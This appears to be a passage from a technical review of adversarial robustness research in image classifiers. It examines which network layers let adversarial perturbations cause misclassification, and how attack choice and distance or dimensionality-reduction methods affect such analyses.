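An attack could give an image of a cat the features of a dog, or features that no ordinary image produces. Siddiqui and Breuel sampled 100 activation vectors from each of 1,000 images. Each vector contains the outputs of all the filters at one position in the image. They used t-SNE to plot the vectors from four depths of a ResNet-50. The vectors from clean and adversarial images had different distributions at every depth, and after the fourth block they hardly overlapped. In an adversarially trained network, the two distributions matched closely, including their peaks.

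They conclude that attacks on ordinary networks work by producing novel feature vectors that the later layers never learned to handle. On adversarially trained networks, which are the hardest to attack, the attacks that still succeed seem to produce features within the ordinary range, so a detector that looks for unusual activations would miss them.

The plots combine all classes, so they can show that a vector is unusual but not which class it is closest to. Siddiqui and Breuel agree with Fort and Lakshminarayanan, whose attacked car did not look like a tortoise in the middle layers, that adversarial vectors are unusual. But Siddiqui and Breuel also claim that the original class cannot be recovered from an adversarial example's activations. The plots don't test this claim, and readouts on a ResNet-152 recovered the class from the middle layers in most cases. Siddiqui and Breuel's evidence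 is that the late layers did not become robust when retrained, but the attack in that experiment was aimed at those same layers.

### The same network trained in a different order

Bakiskan, Cekic and Madhow (2022), in *Early Layers Are More Important For Adversarial Robustness*, ran similar experiments on CIFAR-10 and published the numbers for every cut-off. They used a VGG-16 and a small ResNet with 11.2 million weights, and attacked both with 100 steps of PGD at 8/255. With ordinary training, the ResNet was 94.53% accurate on clean images and 0% under attack. With adversarial training, it was 84.01% accurate on clean images and 48.38% under attack.

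The experiments cover both orders of training, so either the early or the late layers keep their weights from the first round while the other layers start again from random weights. The table gives the ResNet's accuracy under attack for cuts after each of its first three stages, which end at layers 5, 9 and 13 of its 17 main convolutional layers.

| Fixed part, from the first round | Part trained second | Cut after stage 1 | Cut after stage 2 | Cut after stage 3 |
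| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early layers, adversarial | Late layers, ordinary | 1.43% | 12.47% | 29.34% |
| Late layers, ordinary | Early layers, adversarial | 13.58% | 29.83% | 45.81% |
| Early layers, ordinary | Late layers, adversarial | 43.10% | 17.45% | Failed to learn |
| Late layers, adversarial | Early layers, ordinary | 0.21% | 0.00% | 0.05% |

The networks in the first two rows both have adversarially trained early layers and ordinary late ones, but those in the second row are far more robust. The last two rows both combine ordinary early layers with adversarially trained late ones, but with a cut after stage 1, one gives 43.10% and the other 0.21%. The part trained second adapts to the fixed part, and this can matter more than whether it is early or late. Late layers trained on ordinary images can learn to use robust features in a fragile way, and adversarially trained late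 layers can make up for some fragile features.

A fairer test of position compares the second and third rows, where the part trained second is always trained on adversarial images. Retraining the first half of the network gives 29.83%, and retraining the second half gives 17.45%. With three of the four stages retrained, the early stages give 45.81% and the late ones 43.10%. With only one stage retrained, the first stage gives 13.58%, while the last fails to learn, although it contains about three quarters of the weights in a ResNet of this kind. Retraining early layers works better each time, but only by a small margin when three stages are retrained.

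Siddiqui and Breuel describe adversarial training of the early layers as both necessary and sufficient for robustness. The 43.10% result is hard to reconcile with "necessary", at least for the first few layers, because the ResNet lost only about five percentage points with an ordinarily trained first stage once the rest of the network had adapted to it. Most of the loss came from the second stage, which lowered the figure from 43.10% to 17.45%. The VGG-16's results fell sharply at an earlier layer. With its first two convolutional layers fixed after ordinary training, it reached 33.45%, against 42.46% for full adversarial training. With three fixed it reached 22.65%, and with four it couldn't learn. The ResNet's skip connections may explain the difference by preserving more of the image for the later layers to use, but the two networks also had different optimisers.

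Bakiskan and colleagues think the late layers could not learn because the perturbation had grown too much by the time it reached them. To check this, they divided the length of the displacement at each layer by the length of the clean activation. This ratio grew through the layers of the ordinary network, and adversarial training limited it. The gap between the two networks widened quickly in the early layers and more slowly afterwards. This fits their explanation, but they used one set of training settings per network and ran each experiment once, so another training recipe might have trained the late layers more successfully.

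#### Attributing robustness to layers

Resetting and retraining layers changes a network's accuracy even when the type of training image stays the same. Bakiskan and colleagues therefore train each part of the network twice from the same starting point, once on ordinary images and once on adversarial ones, and attribute the difference in results to that part.

They measure this difference mostly in the loss under attack, because accuracy can stay at zero. A network that assigns the wrong class a probability of 0.51 and one that assigns it 0.99 both misclassify the image, but the second is further from being right. Measured by loss, the benefit follows an exponential curve, with the first few layers contributing the most.

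The loss exaggerates how much those layers achieve. With the first stage fixed after adversarial training and the rest trained on ordinary images, the loss is 19.8, compared with 44.2 when the first stage is also trained on ordinary images, but accuracy under attack is still only 1.43%. Part of the drop in loss could be a change in the scale of the scores. When a network is confidently wrong, its loss is roughly the gap between the wrong class's score and the correct class's score, so halving all the scores would halve the loss without correcting any predictions.

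The single-layer experiments avoid this problem because accuracy stays well above zero. Bakiskan and colleagues took the adversarially trained ResNet and retrained one layer at a time on ordinary images. Accuracy under attack fell most when they retrained an early layer. It dropped from about 48% to 14.09% for the first convolutional layer, to 24.76% for the first convolutional layer in stage 3, to 39.17% for the last convolutional layer, and to 45.05% for the output layer.

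Although a single early layer can let an attack through, retraining any one layer of the ordinary ResNet on adversarial images did not make the network robust. Accuracy under attack never exceeded 10%, and the best of the retrained networks classified only 17% of clean images correctly.

### Joining a robust network to an ordinary one

In *On the Functional Similarity of Robust and Non-Robust Neural Representations*, Balogh and Jelasity (2023) used a method called model stitching. They cut two trained ResNet-18 networks at the same block, joined the front of one to the end of the other, and trained only a small layer between them. This layer applies the same linear map, plus constants, to the filter outputs at every position. Training it gives the network much less freedom to change in other ways than retraining thousands or millions of weights does.

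They tested the results with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks that includes two versions of Auto-PGD and one that doesn't use gradients. It is a stricter test than the PGD attacks in the two retraining studies.

When the joining layer was trained on ordinary images, every combination kept its accuracy on clean images, but not all stayed robust to attack. If the front came from an ordinary network, robustness disappeared after the first few blocks. If the front came from a robust network and the end from an ordinary one, robustness survived only when the join was near the output. Joining two robust networks, or even a robust network to itself, also destroyed robustness when the join was in the first half. A small layer trained on clean images could therefore remove robustness by itself, which weakens these results as evidence for the early-layer view.

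Balogh and Jelasity therefore also trained the joining layer on adversarial images. Two robust networks could then be joined anywhere with little loss, but a robust network and an ordinary one generally still could not. The exceptions were joins close to the output, where a robust front kept its robustness with an ordinary end, and, to a lesser extent, joins very close to the input, where a robust end worked behind an ordinary front.

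The first exception is good evidence that the last layers of an ordinary network are not the source of the weakness, since they worked well when attached to the front layers of a robust network. Balogh and Jelasity think they did so because activations near the output are already grouped by class in both kinds of network, so the last layers perform the same simple task. The second exception resembles the 43.10% result in the retraining experiment, where ordinary layers at the very start did little harm.

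A failed join is weaker evidence, because it might have succeeded with a more flexible joining layer or a different training method. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) repeated the robust and ordinary pairings with several training methods. Two of them gave smooth transitions between the networks for clean and adversarial images in every pairing. A third failed in some cases where the end network was ordinary and the joining layer was trained on adversarial images. Some of the apparent incompatibility in the middle of the network may therefore come from the training method.

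### A first layer designed to filter the perturbation

If early layers are the weak point, a better first layer might protect a network without any adversarial training. Suresh, Nayak and Kalyani (2024), in *First line of defense*, tried this with a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10. They replaced the usual first layer of 16 filters, each 3 × 3 pixels, with 256 filters of 15 × 15 pixels, followed by a pooling step that keeps the largest value in each 5 × 5 window. Larger filters combine more pixels, which should smooth out small changes that alternate from one pixel to the next. They changed the rest of the network only to fit the larger number of filters, and trained the whole network on ordinary images.

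The main tests used a budget of 1/255, an eighth of the budget in the CIFAR-10 retraining studies. A supplement gives the results for larger budgets:

| Budget | Ordinary ResNet-20, PGD | New first layer, PGD | Ordinary ResNet-20, AutoAttack | New first layer, AutoAttack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1/255 | 26.26% | 60.23% | 11.40% | 55.23% |
| 2/255 | 3.55% | 36.79% | 0.06% | 27.12% |
| 4/255 | 0.02% | 11.02% | 0.00% | 2.97% |

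At 8/255, the network with the new layer was 0.85% accurate under PGD and 0% under AutoAttack. Its accuracy on clean images was about 83%, compared with 91% for the ordinary network. With the new layer, an attacker needs a larger perturbation, but the layer doesn't give the kind of robustness that adversarial training does. On ImageNet it gave no real protection by itself, so Suresh and colleagues had to combine it with adversarial training.

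The PGD figures probably overstate the networks' robustness. In four of the CIFAR networks with the new layer, 40 steps of PGD lowered accuracy less than the single step of FGSM did, by up to 1.3 percentage points. A many-step attack should do at least as much damage as a single-step one, so PGD wasn't finding the most damaging perturbations. The AutoAttack figures are more reliable.

Suresh and colleagues also tested the parts of the layer separately. At 1/255, larger filters alone or pooling alone raised accuracy under PGD from 27% to about 45%, more filters alone raised it to 30%, and all three together raised it to 60%. They attribute this to less of the perturbation getting through, and report that the difference between clean and perturbed activations after the first residual block was about four times smaller. But they divide this difference by the largest pixel value of the input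 image, not by the size of the activations, so a layer that outputs smaller numbers would appear to filter out more of the perturbation even if it did not.

The design doesn't isolate the first layer either. All the later weights were learned from its output, so the whole network differs from the ordinary one. The experiment shows that changing the architecture of one layer can help against weak attacks, but not how much of the gain arises in that layer.

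### Whether damage in the early layers settles the question

A simple example shows why the retraining results count against the late-layer view. Suppose the early layers reduce each image to one number, 2 for a typical cat and 6 for a typical dog, and an attacker can shift this number by up to 3. A cat's number can then fall anywhere from −1 to 5, and a dog's from 3 to 9. A value of 4 could come from either, so no late layers can classify both correctly, however they are trained. If new early layers limit the shift to 1, cats stay between 1 and 3 and dogs between 5 and 7. A boundary at 4 then separates them, even if the late layers learned it from ordinary images.

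In the experiments, late layers could not become robust when too much of an ordinary network lay in front of them, and ordinary late layers were good enough behind a robust front. *Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers* (2025) reports a similar result for vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. It describes a method for neutralising the effects of an attack in chosen layers. Neutralising them in the first layer alone restored high accuracy, while neutralising them only in the last layers left accuracy near zero. If the misclassification arose in the late layers, correcting those layers should have helped.

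One reply from someone who holds the late-layer view is that robust early layers can hide a weakness in later ones. In the earlier example with nine small enlargements and one large one, removing either the nine small ones or the large one shrank the final displacement at least 30-fold. A successful repair of the early layers therefore doesn't prove that the late ones were sound.

In Bakiskan and colleagues' experiments, robust early layers did not always protect the network from weakness in its later layers. When they kept the first three stages fixed after adversarial training and trained only the last stage and the output layer on ordinary images, accuracy under attack fell from 48.38% to 29.34%.

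Some changes to late layers also help. *IB-RAR* (2023) added a penalty during ordinary training that limits how much information a layer keeps about the input beyond what the label requires. In a VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, the penalty helped most in the last convolutional block and the two fully connected layers after it, and applying it only to these layers worked better than applying it to every layer. The gains were smaller than those from strong adversarial training. In a ResNet-18 on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, the penalty worked best in the last layer, but accuracy under attack was only 6.13%.

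The other reply is that retraining early layers changes everything that comes after them. Even if the late weights stay fixed, they now receive different activations, and the network makes different mistakes. We therefore can't tell from the retrained network at which layer the original one began to favour the wrong class. Retraining can also reduce accuracy on clean images. The ResNet with its first three stages retrained adversarially and its ordinary last stage left alone reached 45.81% accuracy under attack, but its clean accuracy fell from 94.53% to 78.61%. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026), even fine-tuning on blurred or noisy pictures made the correct class appear at an earlier layer. These corruptions were not adversarial examples, but the result suggests that the layer where a class becomes readable depends partly on training.

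The two replies are weaker against the failed attempts to retrain late layers. If only the late half had been at fault, as in a network where the early half adds nothing to the displacement, adversarial training of the late half should have fixed the problem. That training reached 17.45%, and with more ordinary layers in front, the retrained layers learned nothing. Assuming the training itself was sound, the ordinary early and middle layers must have let the attacker mix up the classes before they reached the late layers.

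That conclusion applies to an attacker who knows the new late layers and targets them. It is compatible with the ResNet-152 readout results, which come from a perturbation aimed at the original output. In the one-number example, a late layer might be so sensitive that moving a cat from 2 to 3 is enough to change the output, even though a readout would still classify 3 as a cat. The attacker could have moved it to 5 but had no need to. In that case both the early and late layers are weak, but the attack on the original network exploited the late layers' weakness without fully using that of the early layers.

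## How the type and size of attack change the answer

Minimal-norm attacks tend to stop as soon as the output changes, while fixed-budget attacks keep pushing the activation until they reach their perturbation limit. If the wrong class appears only at the end of a network, the cause could be the network itself or the point at which the attack stopped.

### Stopping just past the boundary

In a simplified example, the last hidden layer is a line, with the centre of the correct class at 0 and the centre of the wrongly predicted class at 10. If the output layer's boundary is at 5, the output always matches the nearest centre. If the boundary is at 3 instead, a minimal-norm attack stops at 3.1. The output is then wrong, but the activation is 3.1 from the correct centre and 6.9 from the wrong one, so most of its neighbours still belong to the correct class. A fixed-budget attack that continues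 to 9 crosses the same boundary but ends 1 from the wrong centre, among neighbours from the wrong class.

With the first attack, only the output layer seems to fail, while with the second, the hidden layers seem to have already switched. The interval between 3 and 5, where the output and the neighbours disagree, is a property of the network, but whether any adversarial example lands there depends on the attack. In a fully collapsed layer, the boundary is halfway between the centres and the interval disappears.

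This may explain why some of the Bratislava group's adversarial examples were still closer to the correct class at the last hidden layer. Bečková writes that the group has no explanation for these examples, but attacks that stop inside the stretch would produce them.

If many adversarial examples lie just past a boundary, a little noise should move them back across it. *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) infers from the success of noise-based defences that a small amount of noise can cancel an adversarial perturbation. In the example, noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 along the line would return an activation at 3.1 to the correct side 42% of the time, but would almost never return one at 9. The paper's experiments suggest that these defences fail against an attacker who looks for an adversarial example further from the original image.

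The size of the attack can also change the layer at which the wrong class appears. Suppose a minimal-norm attack moves the activation 31% of the way to the wrong centre at the last hidden layer, and a perturbation twice as large moves it twice as far at every layer. The table compares two imaginary networks, one in which the share of the distance covered grows by half at every layer and one in which it grows thirtyfold at the last hidden layer. Each entry is the first layer at which the activation is closer to the wrong centre than to the correct one.

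| Size relative to the minimal attack | Growth by half at every layer | Thirtyfold growth at the last hidden layer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | None | None |
| 2 | Last hidden layer | Last hidden layer |
| 4 | Two layers before the last | Last hidden layer |
| 7 | Three layers before the last | Last hidden layer |

If each layer enlarges the share by a factor g, a perturbation r times as large moves the switch about log r / log g layers earlier. For r = 7 and g = 1.5, that is almost five layers. Real networks won't scale this neatly, but the estimate suggests testing several perturbation sizes. If the switch stays at one layer as the perturbation grows, that is good evidence that the layer does something special. If it moves earlier, its position depends on the attack as much as on the network.

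### Perturbation sizes in the Bratislava study

In the CIFAR-10 network of Pócoš and colleagues, the PGD examples, whose neighbours switched class early, were also about seven times as long in L2 as the Carlini-Wagner ones. Since the two attacks differ in norm, size and stopping rule, the difference in neighbours could come from any of these. The average L2 sizes for all three networks and four attacks help a little:

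| Network | Pixel-changing | Elastic-net | Carlini-Wagner | PGD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 2.69 | 1.68 | 1.13 | 2.21 |
| Convolutional, MNIST | 2.86 | 1.83 | 1.38 | 2.35 |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 2.19 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 1.46 |

The pixel-changing attack, which stops as soon as the network misclassifies the image, made the largest L2 changes in all three networks, yet only a slim majority of the neighbours belonged to the predicted class. In the fully connected network, PGD switched almost all the neighbours to the predicted class with perturbations only twice as large in L2 as Carlini-Wagner's. These results suggest that the stopping rule matters more than L2 size. The choice of norm could also matter, because a change concentrated in ten pixels may affect the filters quite differently from one spread over the whole image.

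The group could have tested this with its existing examples. It ran PGD with budgets of 0.01 to 0.05 on CIFAR-10 and 0.01 to 0.15 on MNIST, in steps of 0.01, to get more varied examples, but plotted PGD as a single attack. A separate curve for each budget would show whether the switch moves earlier as the budget grows. But even the smallest budget would not match the Carlini-Wagner examples in size. If L2 size grows in proportion to the largest change to any pixel, which averaged 0.03, a budget of 0.01 gives an L2 size of about 0.5.

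The comparison of norms by Valentim and colleagues has a similar problem. Clean and perturbed images separated earlier under the L∞ attack than under the L2 attack, but size alone might explain the difference. Changing all 3,072 values of an image by 8/255 gives a perturbation with an L2 size of 1.74, about three and a half times the L2 budget of 0.5.

Their comparison of attacks with equal budgets is cleaner. One version of Auto-PGD maximised the cross-entropy loss, the usual training loss. The other two used a loss based on differences between class scores, which doesn't change when all the scores are rescaled. In DENSER, clean and perturbed images separated later in the network under the second loss. The loss an attack optimises can therefore affect the layer at which a difference appears, even at a fixed budget.

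### Neighbours as a measure of attack strength

Papernot and McDaniel proposed using neighbours to measure how strong an attack is. They argue that an adversarial example with many neighbours from the wrong class is less likely to be detected and more likely to fool other networks. Carlini-Wagner examples had particularly few neighbours from the class the network wrongly predicted, and Papernot and McDaniel think this is why their method so often recovered the correct class after that attack. BIM examples had the most neighbours from the wrong class, and the researchers suggest that these examples contain some of that class's characteristics.

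The reported accuracy figures include images that the network still classified correctly under attack. Assuming the neighbour method also classified those correctly, it recovered the correct class for about 38% of the digits that fooled the network under FGSM, 16% under BIM and 94% under Carlini-Wagner. The three attacks rank in the same order for house numbers and traffic signs. FGSM and BIM had the same perturbation budget, so the gap between them reflects how well each attack used it. If Carlini-Wagner stops at the decision boundary, one would expect the much larger gap between it and the other two.

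If an attack's strength is measured by whether it produces wrong neighbours, then strong attacks produce wrong neighbours by definition. The claims about detection and about other networks can be tested. The detection claim has some support, since in ResNet-110 tests by Yun and colleagues, the credibility score did no better than chance against PGD and somewhat better against Carlini-Wagner. For the claim about other networks, Papernot and McDaniel rely on earlier findings that BIM examples often fool other networks.

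### Random noise of equal size

Random noise of the same size as an attack usually does little. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), which introduced FGSM, explains that noise pushes a weighted sum up about as often as down, so its effects tend to cancel. Training on noise gave little protection against FGSM. A network trained with a random change of +ε or −ε to every pixel still misclassified 86.2% of FGSM examples, and one trained with uniform noise between those limits misclassified 90.4%.

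The noise controls of Pócoš and colleagues and Rothauge and colleagues likewise showed that a perturbation's effect depends on its direction as well as its size. Su and colleagues used Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 8/255, which typically has an L2 size at least as large as that of any perturbation their L∞ attack allowed. The noise barely disturbed the collapsed clusters that the attack destroyed.

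Noise can also affect different layers than an attack does. *Interpreting and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks with Neuron Sensitivity* (2019) measures how much neurons' outputs change between a clean image and its perturbed version. The relative change grew layer by layer under attack, but under Gaussian noise it had a peak, which may mean the early, low-level filters are sensitive to noise.

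However, the network usually still classifies the noisy copy correctly, so this control can't separate the effects of an attack from those of misclassification in general. Ordinary test images that the network gets wrong would be a useful second control. The CIFAR-10 network of Pócoš and colleagues has 87.2% accuracy, so it should misclassify about 1,280 of the 10,000 test images without any attack. If the neighbours of these images switched class at the same layer as the neighbours of adversarial examples with similar confidence, the late switch would be a feature of errors in general.

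### Targeted attacks and noise images

The untargeted attacks of Pócoš and colleagues usually ended in a class that was already nearby, so the neighbour ratio probably starts below 1. If the attack instead had to turn a cat into a ship, the ratio would start near 1, and the switch could appear later even if the perturbation grew at the same rate. Fort and Lakshminarayanan tracked a target class in their ResNet-152, which may partly explain why their switch came later than the one in the smaller CIFAR-10 network.

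Su and colleagues ran targeted and untargeted attacks on a ResNet-18 and a VGG-11, using PGD with a budget of 8/255. Under the untargeted attack, the activations of images given a particular wrong label pointed, on average, in nearly the same direction from the common centre as those of clean images of that class, whereas different classes were about 96 degrees apart. This was not guaranteed, because an untargeted attack only tries to make the correct class less probable and could in principle leave the activation near no class.

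Untargeted attacks spread the images unevenly over the wrong classes, which distorts measurements of collapse. The researchers therefore also ran a targeted attack that turned each class into the next one in the list, and it succeeded on every image. The activations again moved close to the mean of the target class, though the lengths of the averages varied. At this fixed budget, the last hidden layer's activations matched the wrong class whether or not the attacker had chosen it. These were training images in networks trained for 400 epochs, long enough for the classes to collapse, so the output and the nearest class mean were unlikely to disagree.

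A confident output doesn't always mean that an activation is close to those of a class's images. The clearest case is the rubbish examples of Pócoš and colleagues, which are noise patterns that a network classifies with high confidence. They made these by running targeted PGD on images of uniformly random pixels, or on images in which each pixel was copied from the same position in a random training image. They assigned the target classes in turn because the networks would otherwise have labeled a large share of the images "8" on MNIST and "frog" on CIFAR-10.

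UMAP, like t-SNE, reduces activations to two dimensions. On UMAP maps, both kinds of rubbish split into ten clusters towards the end of the network, one for each class, but stayed apart from the test images. The soft nearest-neighbour loss also showed this separation in the two MNIST networks. The maps and the loss give different results for which kind of rubbish is closer to real images, so only the separation seems reliable.

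Comparing attacks at equal confidence is complicated because two adversarial examples can have the same output probability while one lies among the training images of the wrong class and the other lies far from all training images. A neighbour ratio would not reveal the difference, because every activation has nearest neighbours, however far away they are. Larger perturbation budgets might make the distant case more common. *Adversarial Examples Detection and Analysis with Layer-wise Autoencoders* (2020) hypothesizes that, as the perturbation grows, adversarial examples move mostly away from the manifold of real data, not along it.

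### Varying the budget layer by layer

Several studies come close to plotting the layer where the switch happens against the attack budget, but none does. Su and colleagues attacked ordinarily trained networks with budgets of 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. The departure from collapse grew steadily with the budget, but they measured it only at the last hidden layer. They did compare layers at 8/255, where a classifier that picks the nearest class mean in an early layer was still right about 40% of the time on adversarial images. This advantage disappeared in later layers.

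In the neuron-sensitivity study, neurons changed more with a larger attack budget at every intermediate layer, but this relationship weakened with depth in the ordinary network. The study interprets this as a sign that the intermediate layers remove noise. The late activations may instead have already reached the wrong class at small budgets, leaving little for a larger budget to change. Measuring which class the activations were near would help decide between these explanations.

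Renkhoff, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks*, scaled perturbations to between 25% and 400% of their original strength and measured their effects on a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet. They compared heatmaps of the image areas that influenced each layer. Adversarial perturbations changed the heatmaps more than Gaussian noise with the same mean and standard deviation did. The changes were generally larger in deeper layers, and the first convolutions of the fourth and fifth blocks were especially vulnerable.

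The attack's effect on the heatmaps didn't grow steadily with its strength. A perturbation a quarter of the original size changed the heatmaps about as much as one two or four times the original size. Renkhoff and colleagues counted a layer as compromised if its heatmap changed more than the median change under noise, and reported probabilities of roughly 40% to 80%. By that definition, noise compromises a layer about half the time, so the lower figures mean little. The heatmaps also don't show which class an activation is near.

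A better experiment would stop different attacks at the same point. One could shrink each PGD perturbation until the output is about to change back, which removes the overshoot but keeps the direction. One could also raise the Carlini-Wagner confidence parameter until its perturbations match PGD's in L2 length, and make a second set that matches PGD's margin between the wrong and correct classes. The experiment should run all of these examples through the same network and record the neighbour ratio and the distance to the nearest training images at every layer. Repeating this over a range of budgets within each norm would show whether the switch moves.

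If the shrunken PGD examples have mostly correct neighbours at the last hidden layer and the enlarged Carlini-Wagner examples have mostly wrong ones, then where each attack stops explains most of the difference between their results. If the results still differ when the attacks have the same size and score lead, the norm or the search method must also matter.

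## How distance measures and dimensionality reduction change the answer

Except for trained readouts, every test of which class an activation resembles uses distances between activations. Researchers measure these distances in different ways, and in deep networks they often reduce the activations to fewer dimensions first. Either choice can change which class an adversarial example seems closest to, even if the network and the attack stay the same.

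### Why researchers shorten activations

Gafvert, Grindrod and colleagues (2024), in *On the hidden layer-to-layer topology of the representations of reality*, ran 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images through a 104-layer residual network. At several layers, they estimated the dimension of the region the activations occupy from each activation's distances to its two nearest neighbours. If activations are spread evenly over a small region of dimension D, the probability that the second neighbour is more than μ times as far away as the first is μ^(−D). The median ratio of the two distances is therefore 2^(1/D). The last column of the table is calculated from this formula.

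| Layer | Numbers per image | Estimated dimension | Typical extra distance to the second neighbour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Input pixels | 3,072 | 32.4 | 2.2% |
| First ReLU | 16,384 | 51.2 | 1.4% |
| End of first stack of blocks | 65,536 | 93.5 | 0.7% |
| End of second stack | 32,768 | 67.0 | 1.0% |
| End of third stack | 16,384 | 44.9 | 1.6% |
| Global average pooling | 256 | 16.2 | 4.4% |

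At the end of the first stack, the second-nearest image is typically less than 1% farther away than the nearest, so a slight change in the distance measure can reorder the neighbours. Collecting more training images wouldn't help, because the ratio of the two distances depends only on the dimension. The order doesn't matter if all the nearby images belong to one class, but in early and middle layers they often don't.

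The dimension also determines how severely distances concentrate, meaning how nearly equal they become. The earlier example with 10,000 neurons, in which an image was almost as close to another class as to its own, assumed that every neuron varies independently. Real activations vary mostly along far fewer directions. If they follow a normal distribution, the squared distance between two images of a class has a relative standard deviation of

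√(2 / PR)

Here PR is the participation ratio, which Salvatore and colleagues used to estimate dimension. Squared distances would differ by only about 0.6% with 65,536 equally variable directions, and by about 15% with 94. Real layers probably fall in between, because a curved region of dimension 94 can bend through many more than 94 directions. Concentration is therefore a problem in these layers, but a smaller one than you would expect from the number of neurons.

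The other reason to shorten activations is to save space. At four bytes per number, the activations of all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images at the end of the first stack take up 13 gigabytes, which one computer can handle. For ImageNet, the activations at an early layer of a ResNet-50 would take up about four terabytes.

### How the reduction methods work

Average pooling replaces each filter's outputs across the image with their mean, which keeps how strongly the filter responds overall but discards where it responds. Residual networks do the same just before their output layer, so pooling there loses nothing the network uses. Pooling in earlier layers loses information about position that later convolutions depend on.

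In *Defense Against Adversarial Images using Web-Scale Nearest-Neighbor Search*, Dubey, van der Maaten and colleagues (2019) took activations from four depths of a ResNet-50, averaged them over positions at each depth, and reduced the result to 256 numbers with PCA. For images 224 pixels wide, the earliest of these layers has 256 filters with 56 × 56 outputs each, so averaging alone reduces it from 802,816 numbers to 256. If a perturbation pushed a filter's outputs up and down independently at the 3,136 positions, averaging would shrink its effect 56-fold. Dubey and colleagues found that neighbours from later layers generally gave more accurate classifications, while those from earlier layers deteriorated less under attack. Some of the earlier layers' robustness may come from the averaging.

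Principal component analysis (PCA) subtracts the average activation and finds the direction along which the activations vary most. Each later direction is the one along which they vary most at right angles to all the previous ones. The reduced activation consists of the original activation's coordinates along the first m directions. No other linear reduction to m numbers loses less of the total variance. PCA does not use class labels, so it discards a direction that separates two classes if the activations vary little along it.

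Random projection multiplies the activation by a matrix of random numbers. The matrix doesn't depend on the data, so an adversarial displacement keeps its length on average, whether it lies in a direction of high or low variance. With m output numbers, the typical relative change in a squared distance is √(2/m), or about 9% for m = 256. This is accurate enough to tell near images from distant ones, but not to preserve the order of the nearest neighbours at the end of the first stack, where the first two typically differ by only 1.5% in squared distance. Reducing the error to 1.5% would take about 9,000 output numbers.

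Hashing speeds up the search for neighbours and need not change the distance measure, but its main risk is missing a neighbour. In one common version of the locality-sensitive hashing that Papernot and McDaniel used, each bit records which side of a random plane through the origin an activation lies on. Two activations at an angle of θ degrees agree on a bit with probability 1 − θ/180. With 16 bits, two activations 10 degrees apart have the same hash 40% of the time, and two that are 60 degrees apart have the same hash 0.15% of the time. With ten independent hashes, the closer pair matches on at least one 99% of the time.

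t-SNE and UMAP produce maps for people to look at, usually in two dimensions. t-SNE turns the distances from each activation to all the others into probabilities, using a bell curve whose width it adjusts so that every activation has roughly the same effective number of neighbours. A setting called perplexity determines that number. It then moves points around on the plane until similar probabilities, computed from a curve with heavier tails, match the originals as closely as possible. Since the width adapts to each activation, a tight cluster and a loose one can look equally large on the map.

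UMAP builds a graph that links each activation to its nearest neighbours, then arranges the points so that linked ones are close together and randomly chosen ones are far apart. It measures each activation's distances relative to its own nearest neighbour, which always gets a link of full strength. An activation far from all the others is therefore linked to its nearest neighbour as strongly as one in the middle of a cluster. UMAP's original description suggested that distances on its maps were meaningful. Dale, Qiu and colleagues (2024) explain in *Towards Predicting the Success of Transfer-based Attacks by Quantifying Shared Feature Representations* that later work revised this, and one can now read UMAP as a refinement of the neighbour graph.

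### How a component with 95% of the variance can change the class

Suppose a layer has two neurons. The three training images of the correct class have activations (−8, 0), (0, 0) and (8, 0), the three of the predicted class have (−7, 3), (1, 3) and (9, 3), and the adversarial example has (1, 0). The nearest image of the correct class is (0, 0), at a distance of 1, and the nearest image of the predicted class is (1, 3), at a distance of 3, so the example is closer to the correct class.

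The first principal component of the six training activations runs almost exactly along the horizontal axis and keeps about 95% of the variance. Along this component, the adversarial example is about 0.06 from the image at (1, 3) and 1.00 from the image at (0, 0), so its nearest neighbour now belongs to the predicted class. The classes differ only in height, but PCA discards height because images of the same class vary so much horizontally.

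The same reduction can also hide a move towards the wrong class. An activation at (0.2, 2) is 1.28 from the nearest image of the wrong class and 2.01 from the nearest image of the correct class. On the first component alone, these distances are 0.82 and 0.24, so the activation still seems closer to the correct class. If this happened throughout the middle of a network, the error would seem to appear only in the last layers, where the classes are far enough apart to dominate the variance.

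The neighbour ratio with k = 3 for the activation at (1, 0) is 2/3 both before and after the reduction. Its three nearest images stay the same, but their order changes. An unchanged ratio therefore does not guarantee that the reduction preserved the neighbourhood.

Neuron scale also matters. Dividing each neuron's values by their standard deviation before PCA leaves only 54% of the variance in the first component, but the nearest image is again (0, 0), at a distance of 0.11, compared with 0.55 for the closest image of the predicted class. A component with much less of the variance can therefore give a better answer. Each neuron's scale in a ReLU network is as arbitrary as a whole layer's. Standardising the neurons removes this arbitrariness, but it also gives neurons that hardly vary as much influence as the rest.

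### How many components a ResNet-18 needs

Harley, Stinis and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Learned Representations of Neural Networks with Principal Component Analysis*, tested how many principal components are needed to classify ordinary images from the layer activations of a ResNet-18 with 92.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10. They standardised the activations from the first pooling layer and each of the eight residual blocks, then projected them onto varying numbers of components, from one up to the full size of the layer. They fitted three classifiers to the reduced training activations: 10 nearest neighbours, nearest class average, and a linear support vector machine, which fits the flat boundary with the widest margin.

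Up to block 4, the nearest-neighbour classifier's accuracy peaked at about 100 components and then fell sharply. The nearest-average classifier levelled off at about the same point, while the support vector machine kept improving up to the full layer. From block 5 onwards, all three matched the network's own accuracy with between one and ten components, and adding more made no difference. In blocks 6 to 8, two or three components were enough for 90% of that accuracy. Harley and colleagues interpret the change between blocks 4 and 5 as the point where the classes collapse to their averages.

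So in the first half of the network, a neighbour test on full activations is not necessarily more accurate than one on 100 components. The small components add noise to every distance and make the neighbours of clean images worse. But they also contain class information, since the support vector machine can use it, and later blocks presumably can too. An attack could move an activation along these components and change the network's answer while the neighbours in the 100-component space stayed much the same.

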